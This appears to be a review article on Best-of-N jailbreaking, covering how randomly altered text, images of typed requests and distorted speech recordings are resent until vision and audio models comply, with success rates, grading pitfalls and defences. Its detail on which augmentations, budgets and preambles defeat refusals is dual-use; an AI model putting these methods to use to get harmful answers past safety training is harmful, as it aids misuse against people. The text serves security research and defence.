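# Best-of-N jailbreaking of vision and audio language models

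## What Best-of-N jailbreaking is and how its success is measured

Best-of-N jailbreaking is a method of getting an AI model to help with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. An input that achieves this is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks rely on persuasive writing, such as a fictional frame around the request. Best-of-N jailbreaking instead keeps the request the same and randomly changes its form, such as the capitalization of typed text, the font of text in an image, or the pitch of a recorded voice. If the model refuses, the attacker resends the request with new random changes until the model complies or the attacker has made N attempts.

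Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They tested it on text, on vision language models (which also accept images) and on audio language models (which also accept sound, including speech). The main models were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash from Google, along with a few systems built on Meta's open Llama 3 models. Every model they tested dates from 2024, so the success rates are measurements of older systems, not current ones.

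### Origin and publication

John Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch jointly led the work. All three belonged to MATS, a research training programme in AI safety; Hughes also worked at the speech-recognition company Speechmatics and Lynch at University College London. The two senior authors, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which also supplied funding and computing credits. The study jailbroke Anthropic's models as well as its competitors'.

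The team discovered the method while red-teaming audio models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a commercial audio model works, so the researchers could only alter a recording, send it and read the reply. Altering one property of the recording at a time achieved little, and they guessed that several alterations at once might do more. Hughes, who had written the project's proposal, found that repeatedly trying random combinations of alterations worked on both audio and image models. Lynch led the text version. The method still needs no access to a model's internal numbers, and it needs no second model to write clever prompts.

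Hughes and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2024 and revised it on 19 December. Before publishing, they disclosed the weakness to other AI laboratories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. They released their code so that others could use it to measure the risk of misuse and design defences, and they also released the recordings of the spoken requests. The peer-reviewed version, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), appeared under the same title in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It has an additional author, Arushi Somani, and its abstract also lists OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, among the systems the method defeats.

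### Vary, submit, grade, repeat

On each try, a program applies a random set of augmentations to the harmful request. Augmentations are changes to the form of a request that leave its meaning intact. The program sends the altered request to the target model, and a second model grades the reply as harmful or harmless. If the reply is harmless, the program applies a new random set of augmentations to the original request and tries again. The run for that request ends at the first harmful reply.

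Best-of-N jailbreaking makes each attempt without using the results of earlier ones, whereas other automated attacks use each refusal to revise the prompt. This makes the attack wasteful but very easy to run, because the attempts can be sent in any order or all at once.

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, both the augmentations and the model's choice of words are random, the latter to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. A model that refuses a request once may answer the identical request the next time. Each repetition with changes therefore combines a new input with a new random sample of the model's output, and much of the later argument about the method concerns how to separate their effects.

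### What an attack success rate counts

The test requests came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. Hughes and colleagues used the 159 direct requests in its standard test category, leaving out requests that concern copyright or depend on an accompanying context. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of the 159 requests that draw at least one harmful answer within N tries. The main experiments allowed up to 10,000 tries per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

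The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading. It suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, but the number is the fraction of goals that an attacker reaches, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A model could refuse 7,199 out of every 7,200 inputs and still have an ASR of 100%.

Which of two models looks safer can depend on N. Suppose model A always answers the same fifth of the test requests and always refuses the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering any request on each try. With one try per request, A has an ASR of 20% and B has an ASR of 0.1%, so B looks far safer. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At N = 7,200, this gives B an ASR of 99.9%, while A's is still 20%.

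Both figures are correct. The rate at N = 1 measures how often a single request succeeds, while the rate at N = 7,200 measures how often an attacker succeeds within 7,200 automated attempts. The ranking of real attacks can also change with N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random augmentation with another attack, ADV-LLM, on GPT-4.1-mini. Augmentation did worse with one attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth.

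Researchers do not always account for this difference when they publish comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a competitor. The paper's method was given 392 answers per request, while the competitor was given one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

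### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The formula also applies to grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will almost certainly flag at least one over 7,200 tries at the same request. A model that never gave harmful help would then have a measured attack success rate close to 100%.

Graders in actual use are often much less accurate than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to the small open model Llama 2, a hundred times each. The ASR was 100% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 50% when a language model scored the same experiment for specific and convincing answers. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), a blind human audit of one model's answers confirmed only 14% of the jailbreaks that one automated judge flagged, but 79%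 of those flagged by HarmBench's own classifier.

Hughes and colleagues graded replies with GPT-4o, using HarmBench's grading instructions. To reduce recurring false positives, they filtered out replies that were 50 words or shorter, merely restated the request, or tried to decipher a garbled message without acting on it. They then read every reply the grader had flagged and removed the remaining false positives. This manual check is the main reason to trust their success rates more than those of studies that rely on automated grading alone.

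Human review leaves some errors uncorrected, and most of them make the attack look weaker than it was. People read only the flagged answers, so a harmful answer that GPT-4o missed was not counted. A false alarm also stopped the run for that request. When reviewers later overturned the verdict, the request was counted as a failure even though it had tries left. The authors say this is why some curves, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, flatten at large N.

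"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" counts an answer as successful if it gives the user information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information is incomplete. The paper's rationale is that fragments can also help someone with bad intentions, and it reports that most successful answers were comprehensive. An attack success rate (ASR) of 50% therefore means that the model gave relevant information on half of the requests, but not necessarily usable instructions. The grading did not test whether the information was correct.

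The researchers turned off the optional safety filter in the API for Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The Gemini figures therefore reflect the models' own refusals.

### Averaging over simulated runs

The number of tries needed for a jailbreak to succeed depends partly on luck. A model might comply with a request on try 12 in one run and on try 900 in another. Repeating the experiment many times would average this out, but each repeat would require thousands of tries for each of 159 requests. Hughes and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, a statistical technique that resamples the data from one run to simulate many.

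For each request, the researchers had a record of failed attempts, ending in a success if the model ever complied. To simulate one run, they drew results from every request's record in random order, without replacement, stopping if they drew the success. They simulated 100 runs. The paper's curves show the average attack success rate (ASR) over these runs at each N, and the error bars show how widely the runs varied.

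Shuffling can move a success earlier than it actually occurred, but never later. If a model first answered a request on try 400, the success is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 400 after shuffling, so a quarter of the simulated runs count the request as broken within 100 tries. The averaged curve therefore lies on or above the curve from the raw record for most of its length, and it probably overstates the attack's success rate somewhat at small N. The two curves meet at the full N, where the rate is a simple count.

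### The text results as a yardstick

With up to 10,000 tries per request, the text version reached an ASR of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers sent Sonnet each request once, in plain form, the ASR was 0.6%, or one request out of 159. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest ASR of the main models, at 50%, and it had refused every plain request.

Within 100 tries, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% to GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o run cost about $9 for the whole set. A version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing as it starts to produce harmful content, was harder to jailbreak than an undefended Llama model, but the attack still succeeded on 52% of requests within 10,000 tries. In an online discussion in December 2024, Hughes reported a 69.2% success rate after 3,000 tries on o1-mini, a small reasoning model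 from OpenAI, with the rate rising much as it did on Sonnet.

### The claim, and two questions about it

Hughes and colleagues conclude from these results, and from matching ones for images and speech, that even capable language models remain sensitive to "seemingly innocuous changes to inputs", and that attackers can exploit this in every kind of input a model accepts.

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes changes to a request, such as odd capitals or a raised voice, that add no argument and do not disguise it, so a person would still recognise it. The models refused nearly all of the plain text requests, yet the method got harmful answers from every model tested, whichever company had made it. The same method worked on text, pictures and sound, with only the list of changes replaced. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 70% across models and input types. This is strong evidence that safety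 training had not taught the models to recognise a harmful request by its meaning, because the changes should then have made no difference. Pictures and recordings make the problem worse, because pitch, speed and position vary continuously and developers cannot train a model on every version of a request.

Readers of the paper disagree about whether the attack succeeds mainly because it changes the request or because it tries so many times. The success rate against Sonnet rises from 0.6% to 78%, but the second figure reflects both altered requests and up to 10,000 times as many of them. Separating the two effects requires a resampling baseline, in which the attacker repeats the unchanged request equally often. Hughes and colleagues ran one and concluded that the augmentations contribute a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues, working with older models, found plain repetition to be a strong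 attack by itself and want every new jailbreak measured against it. If the changes matter most, safety training has failed to cover the many forms a request can take. But if repetition matters most, refusal was only ever the likely outcome, and an attacker could get an answer by sending the same request enough times.

In the experiments, ASR rose with N along a fairly regular curve, but it is uncertain whether the trend continues at larger N. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the method may eventually succeed on any request, though they add that this needs testing at much larger N. Feng and colleagues derive a similar curve from statistical assumptions about how the difficulty of requests varies. Biroli rejects a single fixed law after running up to 10,000 tries per request on small open models. The question matters for safety testing because a laboratory that can run only a few hundred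 tries per request wants to estimate how often an attacker with a million tries would succeed, and its estimate will depend on which curve it extends.

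## Images: written requests in varying type, colour and position

In the image version of Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program draws the words of the harmful request in an image on each try and sends it with a short, harmless typed line telling the model to follow the request in the image. Only the image varies between tries.

### The random images

Each picture starts as a black rectangle of random height and width. The program scatters dozens of coloured blocks of random size over it, many of them overlapping, and writes the request on top in a random font. The size, thickness and colour of the letters also vary, as does the text's starting position. If the words run off the edge, the program draws new pictures until they fit.

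Hughes and colleagues did not alter the words in the images, so a model that can read the picture gets a correctly spelled request. In the text experiments, by contrast, the program shuffled letters within words, changed capitals at random and replaced occasional characters. Some of the images were probably close to unreadable, because the program chose the colour of the letters without regard to the colours behind them. Its check for text too large to fit doesn't detect text that is too faint.

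The researchers tested six commercial models with these pictures. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they used OpenAI's low-detail setting, which gives the model a coarser version of each picture.

### Why a model may treat words in a picture differently

In a typical vision language model, an image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the typed words. When a request is written in the picture, the language model has to work out the words from numbers that describe shapes and colours. If most of its safety training used typed requests, it may recognise a harmful request less reliably in a picture than in typed text.

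Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of commercial models, so the evidence for this explanation comes from open ones. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with many combinations of typed questions and pictures, and found that refusal depended mainly on the typed words. In one test, the typed message was a neutral instruction to list the steps of whatever the picture showed. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the picture was a harmful scene, and between 62% and 100% of the time when it contained a harmful written request. Li and colleagues suggest that reading the request activates the safety mechanism that the model learned from text.

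That mechanism still worked slightly less well for text in images than for typed text. Eight of the ten models refused requests written in images less often than requests typed directly, and the average refusal rate was 88% for images and 93% for typed requests. The comparison is inexact because the neutral instruction slightly changes the task.

Li and colleagues also looked for individual neurons, a model's small computing units, that cause refusal. For typed requests they found about 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and suppressing them cut refusals substantially. For harmful pictures they found between zero and nine per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) instead strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing typed requests, which can be found without image examples.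 This made open models refuse more harmful image inputs, but it could also make them refuse safe ones. Safety training on text therefore seems to carry over partly to pictures.

### Image and text results on the same models

From this evidence one might expect images to be the more successful attack. With up to 7,200 tries per request, they were less successful on every model, as the attack success rates (ASRs) show:

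| Model | Images | Text | Gap in points | Text tries that reach the image rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 77% | 44 | about 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | 92% | about 4 | 1,000 to 7,200 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 87% | 31 | 100 to 250 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 94% | 27 | 100 to 250 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 48% | 23 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 61% | 15 | 1,000 to 7,200 |

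The last column comes from the text rates that Hughes and colleagues list for selected numbers of tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an attacker would have succeeded on about as many requests with 50 altered text messages as with 7,200 pictures. On Claude 3 Opus, the two attacks differed by only about six requests out of 159, which could easily be chance or grading error.

The order of the models also changes. With text, Sonnet was easier to jailbreak than Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With images, only Gemini 1.5 Pro was harder to jailbreak than Sonnet. Opus, made by the same company as Sonnet, was the easiest of the six to jailbreak with images. It was easier to jailbreak than Sonnet by 55 points with images but only 15 with text, so testing only typed requests would have understated the gap between them. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful information on about 40 of the 159 requests.

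One passage in the paper gives a different figure for Sonnet, 56% after 500 image tries. This must be a mistake, because the paper elsewhere reports 32% after 6,000 tries, and the rate cannot fall as tries are added. The 56% figure matches Sonnet's text result at 500 tries.

### What the gap can and cannot show

The text and image attacks changed the request in different ways, so the results don't show that these models were safer with pictures than with typing. The text attack misspelled the request, while the image attack changed only its appearance, and misspelling may be better at weakening refusal. Hughes and colleagues did not test pictures of the same misspelled requests, which would have been a fairer comparison.

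Their own results suggest that wording matters a great deal. In a further experiment, the researchers put a passage designed to weaken refusal before each request and drew both in the image. The ASR after 6,000 tries rose from 32% to 70% on Sonnet, from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o, and from 45% to 100% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These images varied less than the originals because the researchers fixed the size, thickness and position of the letters to make the longer text fit. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the images did slightly better than text with an added passage, which reached 94%. The passages may have differed between images and text, so this comparison is also imperfect, but it shows that the original gap was not a fixed property of the model's vision.

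Another possible cause is that the models could not read some of the pictures. Those tries count as failed attacks even though safety training played no part. The low-detail setting may have made this worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though probably not by much, since the pictures were only a few hundred pixels across. The setting cannot explain the gaps on the Claude and Gemini models. Counting the pictures each model misread would help to show how much legibility mattered.

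Attaching an image, even a blank one, can also change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models typed requests with and without a blank image. Some were harmless questions that sound risky, such as questions about privacy or self-harm. The image raised refusals of these questions from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o-mini and from 12% to 63% on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, but hardly changed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the requests were harmful, the image reduced harmful answers on some models, from 18% to none on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but increased them from 48% to 81% on the open model Pixtral 12B.

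Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant details of the image also affected how often models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on risky-sounding questions was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one. GPT-4o-mini, the only model that both studies tested, varied little with such details. These tests gave the full request as text alongside the image, so they do not measure how models handle writing inside an image. But the image attack varies background colour and image size, so the results suggest one reason why random images might help an attacker on some models. They also suggest that part of the gap on GPT-4o-mini could come from the model refusing more often whenever an image is present.

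The table therefore shows that random typography was the weaker of these two attacks, but not how safely a model handles images in general compared with typed text.

### Optimised images and the problem of transfer

Much of the earlier research on image jailbreaks instead used pictures whose pixels were adjusted step by step to make harmful answers to typed requests more likely. The attacker makes these pictures on an open model because the method requires access to the model's internal calculations. Closed commercial models don't give that access, so the attacker has to hope that a picture made on an open model will also work on a closed one, an effect researchers call transfer.

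Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to test whether an image optimised to jailbreak one model would also work on others. Six people, including Hughes, worked on both this paper and the Best-of-N paper. The image always worked on the model used to make it, usually within 500 optimisation steps. It had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but transferred no better to others.

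Transfer improved only between nearly identical models. When the researchers tried an image on models that differed from the original only in some additional training data, the share of answers that were both harmful and useful rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the original model. An image optimised on eight models closely related to a target could work almost as well as a direct attack, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight models that closely related to a commercial one.

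Random typographic images don't have to transfer between models, because the attacker sends them straight to the target and keeps whichever one works. The attacker needs many tries, however, and has to repeat them for each new request, whereas one optimised image can work for many requests. The failure of optimised images to transfer therefore did not show that closed models were safe from image attacks in general.

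Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transfer, and later work has reported some. In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2025) searched for images in a different way and achieved success rates of up to 60% on commercial models.

### Harmful writing in images on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 7,200-try image test on current models. The closest measurements come from Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, a peer-reviewed paper from the machine learning conference ICML. For comparison with their own attacks, they ran two older ones, TYPO and FigStep, that put harmful text in an image. They used HarmBench requests and allowed one or five tries:

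| Model | TYPO, 1 try | TYPO, 5 tries | FigStep, 1 try | FigStep, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.9% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.5% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of these requests, while the two open Qwen models refused far fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, resisted TYPO well but answered almost half of the FigStep requests within five tries, a higher rate than random typography achieved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7,200 tries. This shows that a newer model can still be vulnerable to harmful writing in a picture, but not that Anthropic's models became less safe, because the models and attacks are different.

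Azulay and colleagues also graded more strictly than Hughes and colleagues did. An answer counted only if a majority of three AI judges found it clear, useful and actionable, and ties went to the lower score. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models tested. The low five-try rates on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not show how often an attacker with thousands of tries would succeed.

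OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of requests for forbidden content that combine text and an image. OpenAI found the three GPT-5.6 models generally on par with their predecessors, with no statistically significant declines. The description does not mention repeated tries or say how many of the images contain writing. OpenAI also measured how resistance changes as an attacker's budget grows, but it used jailbreaks that develop over several turns of conversation. In that test, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed much like GPT-5.5.

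The budget test ran on the model without the full set of protections used in the public service. These include classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer as the model writes it, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Thousands of pictures carrying the same request might well form such a pattern, so a rerun on the model alone could give a higher success rate than an attacker would achieve against the public service.

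## Audio: spoken requests at varying speed, pitch and volume, with background sound

In the audio version of Best-of-N jailbreaking, the harmful request is a recording of a person speaking. On each try, a program changes how the recording sounds but not the words. Hughes and colleagues had voice actors record the 159 requests.

### How an audio language model takes in speech

Open audio language models typically have three parts. An encoder, often taken from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, converts the recording into lists of numbers that describe its sound over time. An adapter, usually a single simple layer, converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes the answer.

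DiVA, the only open model in the audio experiments, has this design and builds on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its developers trained it to respond to a spoken request as Llama responds to the same words in writing. In principle, this training should make DiVA refuse spoken requests that Llama refuses in writing.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's design. The model may use an encoder and an adapter, or it may split sound into discrete units and process them much as it processes words. Tests by Hughes and colleagues suggest that it also filters its input for speech. In these tests, it detected background noise and music but misidentified them, whereas Gemini recognised background music in every clip. Both models detected changes in speed but often described clips with different volume or echo as identical. Changes that a model cannot describe might still affect its responses.

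### Six changes to every recording

The program changed the clip's speed and pitch, added background speech and noise, changed the volume, and added background music, in that order. The order affects the result because each step acts on everything already in the clip. For example, the pitch change altered the speaker's voice but none of the background sound, which the program added later.

The researchers used the same recordings of background speech, noise and music throughout, and varied only their loudness. Six numbers therefore describe each altered clip, which made it easier to look for patterns in the clips that worked.

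Speed could fall to about a third of normal or rise to almost triple, and pitch could move by more than an octave in either direction. But the program drew its values from a bell curve, so extreme values were rare. About two-thirds of the clips played at 0.8 to 1.3 times normal speed.

In a test with 480 tries on Gemini 1.5 Flash, this moderate spread worked better than a narrower or a wider one. Very distorted clips probably fail because the model can't interpret them. In separate tests, success fell almost to zero on every model when speech ran at more than three times normal speed.

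The paper gives the loudness of the background as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the request with the power of the background. Its two explanations of the scale contradict each other. According to one appendix, the background is inaudible at −10 decibels and drowns out the request at 30. Another appendix uses the standard meaning, in which the background gets louder as the ratio falls, so that it has ten times the power of the request at −10 decibels and a thousandth of it at 30. The ratios drawn were centred on 10 decibels, so on the standard meaning the request typically had about ten times the power of each background sound.

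### Audio and text results

With up to 7,200 tries per request, the attack success rates (ASRs) were:

| Model | Audio | Text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | +11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | +10 |
| GPT-4o (Realtime API for audio) | 71% | 87% | −16 |
| DiVA | 87% | no result | – |

Both Gemini models were easier to jailbreak with speech than with text, while GPT-4o was harder. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 39 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro's with typed requests but only 12 points above with spoken ones. All three models were more vulnerable to speech than to images.

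Only the text attack misspelled the requests, which weakens this comparison as it did the one between text and images. GPT-4o also appears to filter out non-speech sound, which may have removed some of the variation that the audio attack relies on.

Other evidence suggests that Gemini's safeguards are weaker for speech than for text. Hughes and colleagues found that fixed opening passages designed to make a model less likely to refuse generally worked better on both Gemini models when spoken than when typed.

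Grading errors probably made the Gemini audio rates slightly too low. Gemini sometimes transcribed or described a recording instead of answering it, and the automated grader mistook some of these replies for harmful help. The grader's false positive rate was 14% for Flash and 11% for Pro in audio, compared with 3% and 5% in text. Because false positives ended runs early, correcting for them would probably widen the gap between audio and text.

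DiVA's 87% attack success rate may be due more to its language model than to the speech input. The text attack reached 94% on a Llama model of the same size within 10,000 tries, so DiVA's language model may have had little resistance to jailbreaking even without speech.

### What the GPT-4o figure covers

The researchers tested GPT-4o through OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for developers that also powers ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They did not test the ChatGPT app, which may have had further safeguards. The API returns both text and synthesised speech, and the researchers graded the text. They limited answers from all the audio models to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which left little room for detailed instructions.

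The GPT-4o figure may cover 159 requests or only 74. The main description of the audio experiments gives 159, but an appendix footnote about "GPT-4o audio results" gives 74, because of limits on API use. The footnote belongs to a separate test of single changes, but its wording could apply to every GPT-4o audio experiment.

The reported success rate could come from either 159 or 74 requests. The paper's introduction gives the rate as 72%, and its results section gives 71%. Success on 114 of 159 requests would be 71.7%, and success on 53 of 74 would be 71.6%. Either figure rounds to 72% and truncates to 71%.

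With 74 requests, each would count for 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.6, so the result would be less precise. The comparison with text would also depend on whether those 74 were typical of the full set. GPT-4o would still have given harmful answers to most of the spoken requests tested.

### Single changes and universal combinations

Before developing the full attack, Hughes and colleagues changed one property at a time. They used a synthetic American voice and tested speed, pitch, volume, reverberation and the three kinds of background sound. They also tried other accents and emotional tones. No single change raised the ASR by more than about 5 points, although DiVA's results varied more between voices than Gemini's did.

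Some changes helped a little more than others. Background noise and music worked best when they were quieter than the request. Background speech rarely helped, probably because a second voice made the request harder to understand. The authors suggest that the models' training had included ordinary sound changes like these.

The researchers then looked for a universal combination, one set of changes that would work on many requests, as some optimised images do. They applied 480 random combinations to all the requests on both Gemini models, and none succeeded on more than 4% of the requests.

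More systematic searches did little better:

- **Combining the best single changes.** The researchers shortlisted the two most successful values of each change and tested every mixture. The best mixture reached 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Improvements on the requests used for the search largely disappeared on new ones.
- **Adding one change at a time.** A program kept whichever addition raised success most on a set of 60 prompts. Success on that set stopped rising after 12 steps, and there was no improvement on other prompts.
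- **Evolutionary search.** A program repeatedly adjusted its random draws towards combinations that had done well. The ASR showed no upward trend, even on borderline requests that the model already answered about half the time.

The audio attack's high ASR therefore came from different combinations succeeding on different requests. The researchers found no link between the subject of a request and the changes that worked on it. They also trained a statistical model to tell successful clips from failed ones, using the six values and a numerical description of the original recording. It scored 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Such weak predictions would be of little use for choosing the next clip, which helps explain why random search was competitive.

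Two attempts with sounds other than speech also failed. The Gemini models could not decode Morse code, and they refused typed questions that referred to the sound of a weapon in an accompanying recording.

### A larger effect from reverberation

Reverberation, the echo that lingers in a room or other space, had minimal impact in these tests, and the main attack did not use it. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) found a much larger effect. The researchers converted 520 harmful instructions into synthetic speech in six languages and tested them on five open models, including DiVA. One reverberation effect, based on the resonance of guitar performances, raised the average success rate by 27 points.

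| Test | Reverberation | Without | With | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, six languages | Guitar | 6.2% | 33.6% | 27.4 |
| Five models, English | Guitar | 2.0% | 17.6% | 15.6 |
| DiVA, English | Guitar | 1.0% | 14.6% | 13.7 |
| DiVA, English in six regional accents | Room | 1.5% | 27.7% | 26.2 |

Language explains part of the disagreement. The effect was smallest in English, the language Hughes's team used, while the average rise in Italian was 34 points. But even the rise of almost 16 points in English is far more than Hughes's team found.

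Both teams tested DiVA, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation either. The unusual guitar effect cannot be the whole explanation, because an ordinary room effect also made DiVA much more likely to give answers graded as harmful. But the two teams used different echo recordings, so the exact kind of reverberation may matter.

The two teams also used different requests, voices and graders. Roh and colleagues counted an answer as a success if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled it unsafe. Hughes's team used a grader that judged whether the answer carried out the harmful request. An echo could make a model misunderstand a request and give an unsafe answer that doesn't carry it out, which might count as a success only under Roh's method. This is a possible cause rather than a known error, since Roh and colleagues checked their grader's accuracy.

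Results on unaltered speech suggest that these differences in method matter. DiVA answered only about 1% of the plain English recordings in the multilingual study, but in the tests by Hughes's team it gave harmful answers to direct requests more often than the Gemini models did. Grading one set of DiVA's answers by both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grader.

Hughes's team found that single changes have little effect, but this may not hold for models and conditions they did not test. Likewise, the reverberation result may not hold for GPT-4o or Gemini, which Roh and colleagues did not test.

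Their study also found mixed evidence on whether speech is riskier than text. Its abstract reports that audio attacks had 3.1 times the success rate of text attacks, but that figure matches only the German results. Across all six languages, unaltered recordings succeeded 6.2% of the time and typed requests 3.9%, a ratio of 1.6. In English, typed requests succeeded slightly more often.

Synthetic voices designed for accented English had an average success rate of 2.5%, compared with 11.4% for voices designed for other languages but reading English. The odd pronunciation of a mismatched voice may matter more than the accent itself.

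### Later benchmarks and a 20-try test

Researchers have since built larger test sets for spoken attacks. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) introduced AJailBench, which has a base set of 1,495 prompts and examines changes in sound as well as harmful wording. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also converted existing text jailbreaks into speech to test whether safety training on text carries over to audio.

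The closest later test of Best-of-N jailbreaking is *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), from National Taiwan University. The team sent 100 harmful requests to ten open models, with up to 20 tries per request. One version of the attack altered the recordings much as Hughes's team did, for example by changing speed and pitch or adding noise and echo. It raised the average ASR from 7.1% for one plain try to 22.3%.

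Another version generated new speech for each try, varying the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender and pace, and reached 45.8%. But it also translated most of the requests into other languages, so this result does not show that a new voice alone is more effective than processing the sound.

Within 20 tries, sound processing succeeded on 62% of requests to Audio Flamingo 3 but only 1% of requests to Qwen3-Omni. The version with new voices and languages reached 24% on Qwen3-Omni. An average across open models is therefore a poor guide to any one system.

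Altering the audio was also an inefficient attack at this scale. Rewriting each request as a role-play scenario succeeded 37.6% of the time on a single try and took about 12 seconds per request, compared with 58 seconds for 20 altered recordings.

### Defences for spoken requests

Feng and colleagues tested two defences against the same attacks. The first, VoiceShield, is a classifier that screens recordings before they reach the model. The second was a written instruction for the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. The team also sent 100 harmless requests, without any attack, to measure how often each defence interfered with ordinary use.

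| Defence | ASR, one plain try | ASR, 20 processed recordings | ASR, 20 new voices and languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Written instruction | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield barely reduced the success of either repeated attack, but it nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests. The written instruction prevented about nine in ten of the successful attacks that used processed recordings, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

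The instruction increased refusals of harmless requests more on some models than on others. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut the ASR for processed recordings from 62% to 1% but raised these refusals from 6% to 53%. On MiDashengLM, another open model, it cut the ASR from 37% to 7% and raised refusals only from 5% to 14%. A developer would need to test the instruction on its own model before deciding whether to use it.

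Roh and colleagues tried a similar defence, giving models three examples of unsafe questions with safe answers. For attacks in German and Italian, it reduced attack success on most of the models but did not consistently help MiniCPM.

Some other defences add random noise to a recording to disrupt finely tuned changes hidden in it. Noise is unlikely to stop Best-of-N jailbreaking, because an attacker who already sends thousands of random variations can keep trying. Other methods strengthen the model's internal activity associated with refusal, or retrain the model on harmful recordings. The survey by Feng and colleagues describes these defences but does not test them against repeated attempts.

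### Current voice models

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models introduced in July 2026 as the new defaults in ChatGPT. Testers tried to break the models' safety training in several ways, including with "audio-specific perturbations", but the card gives no success rates for these attacks or results for repeated tries.

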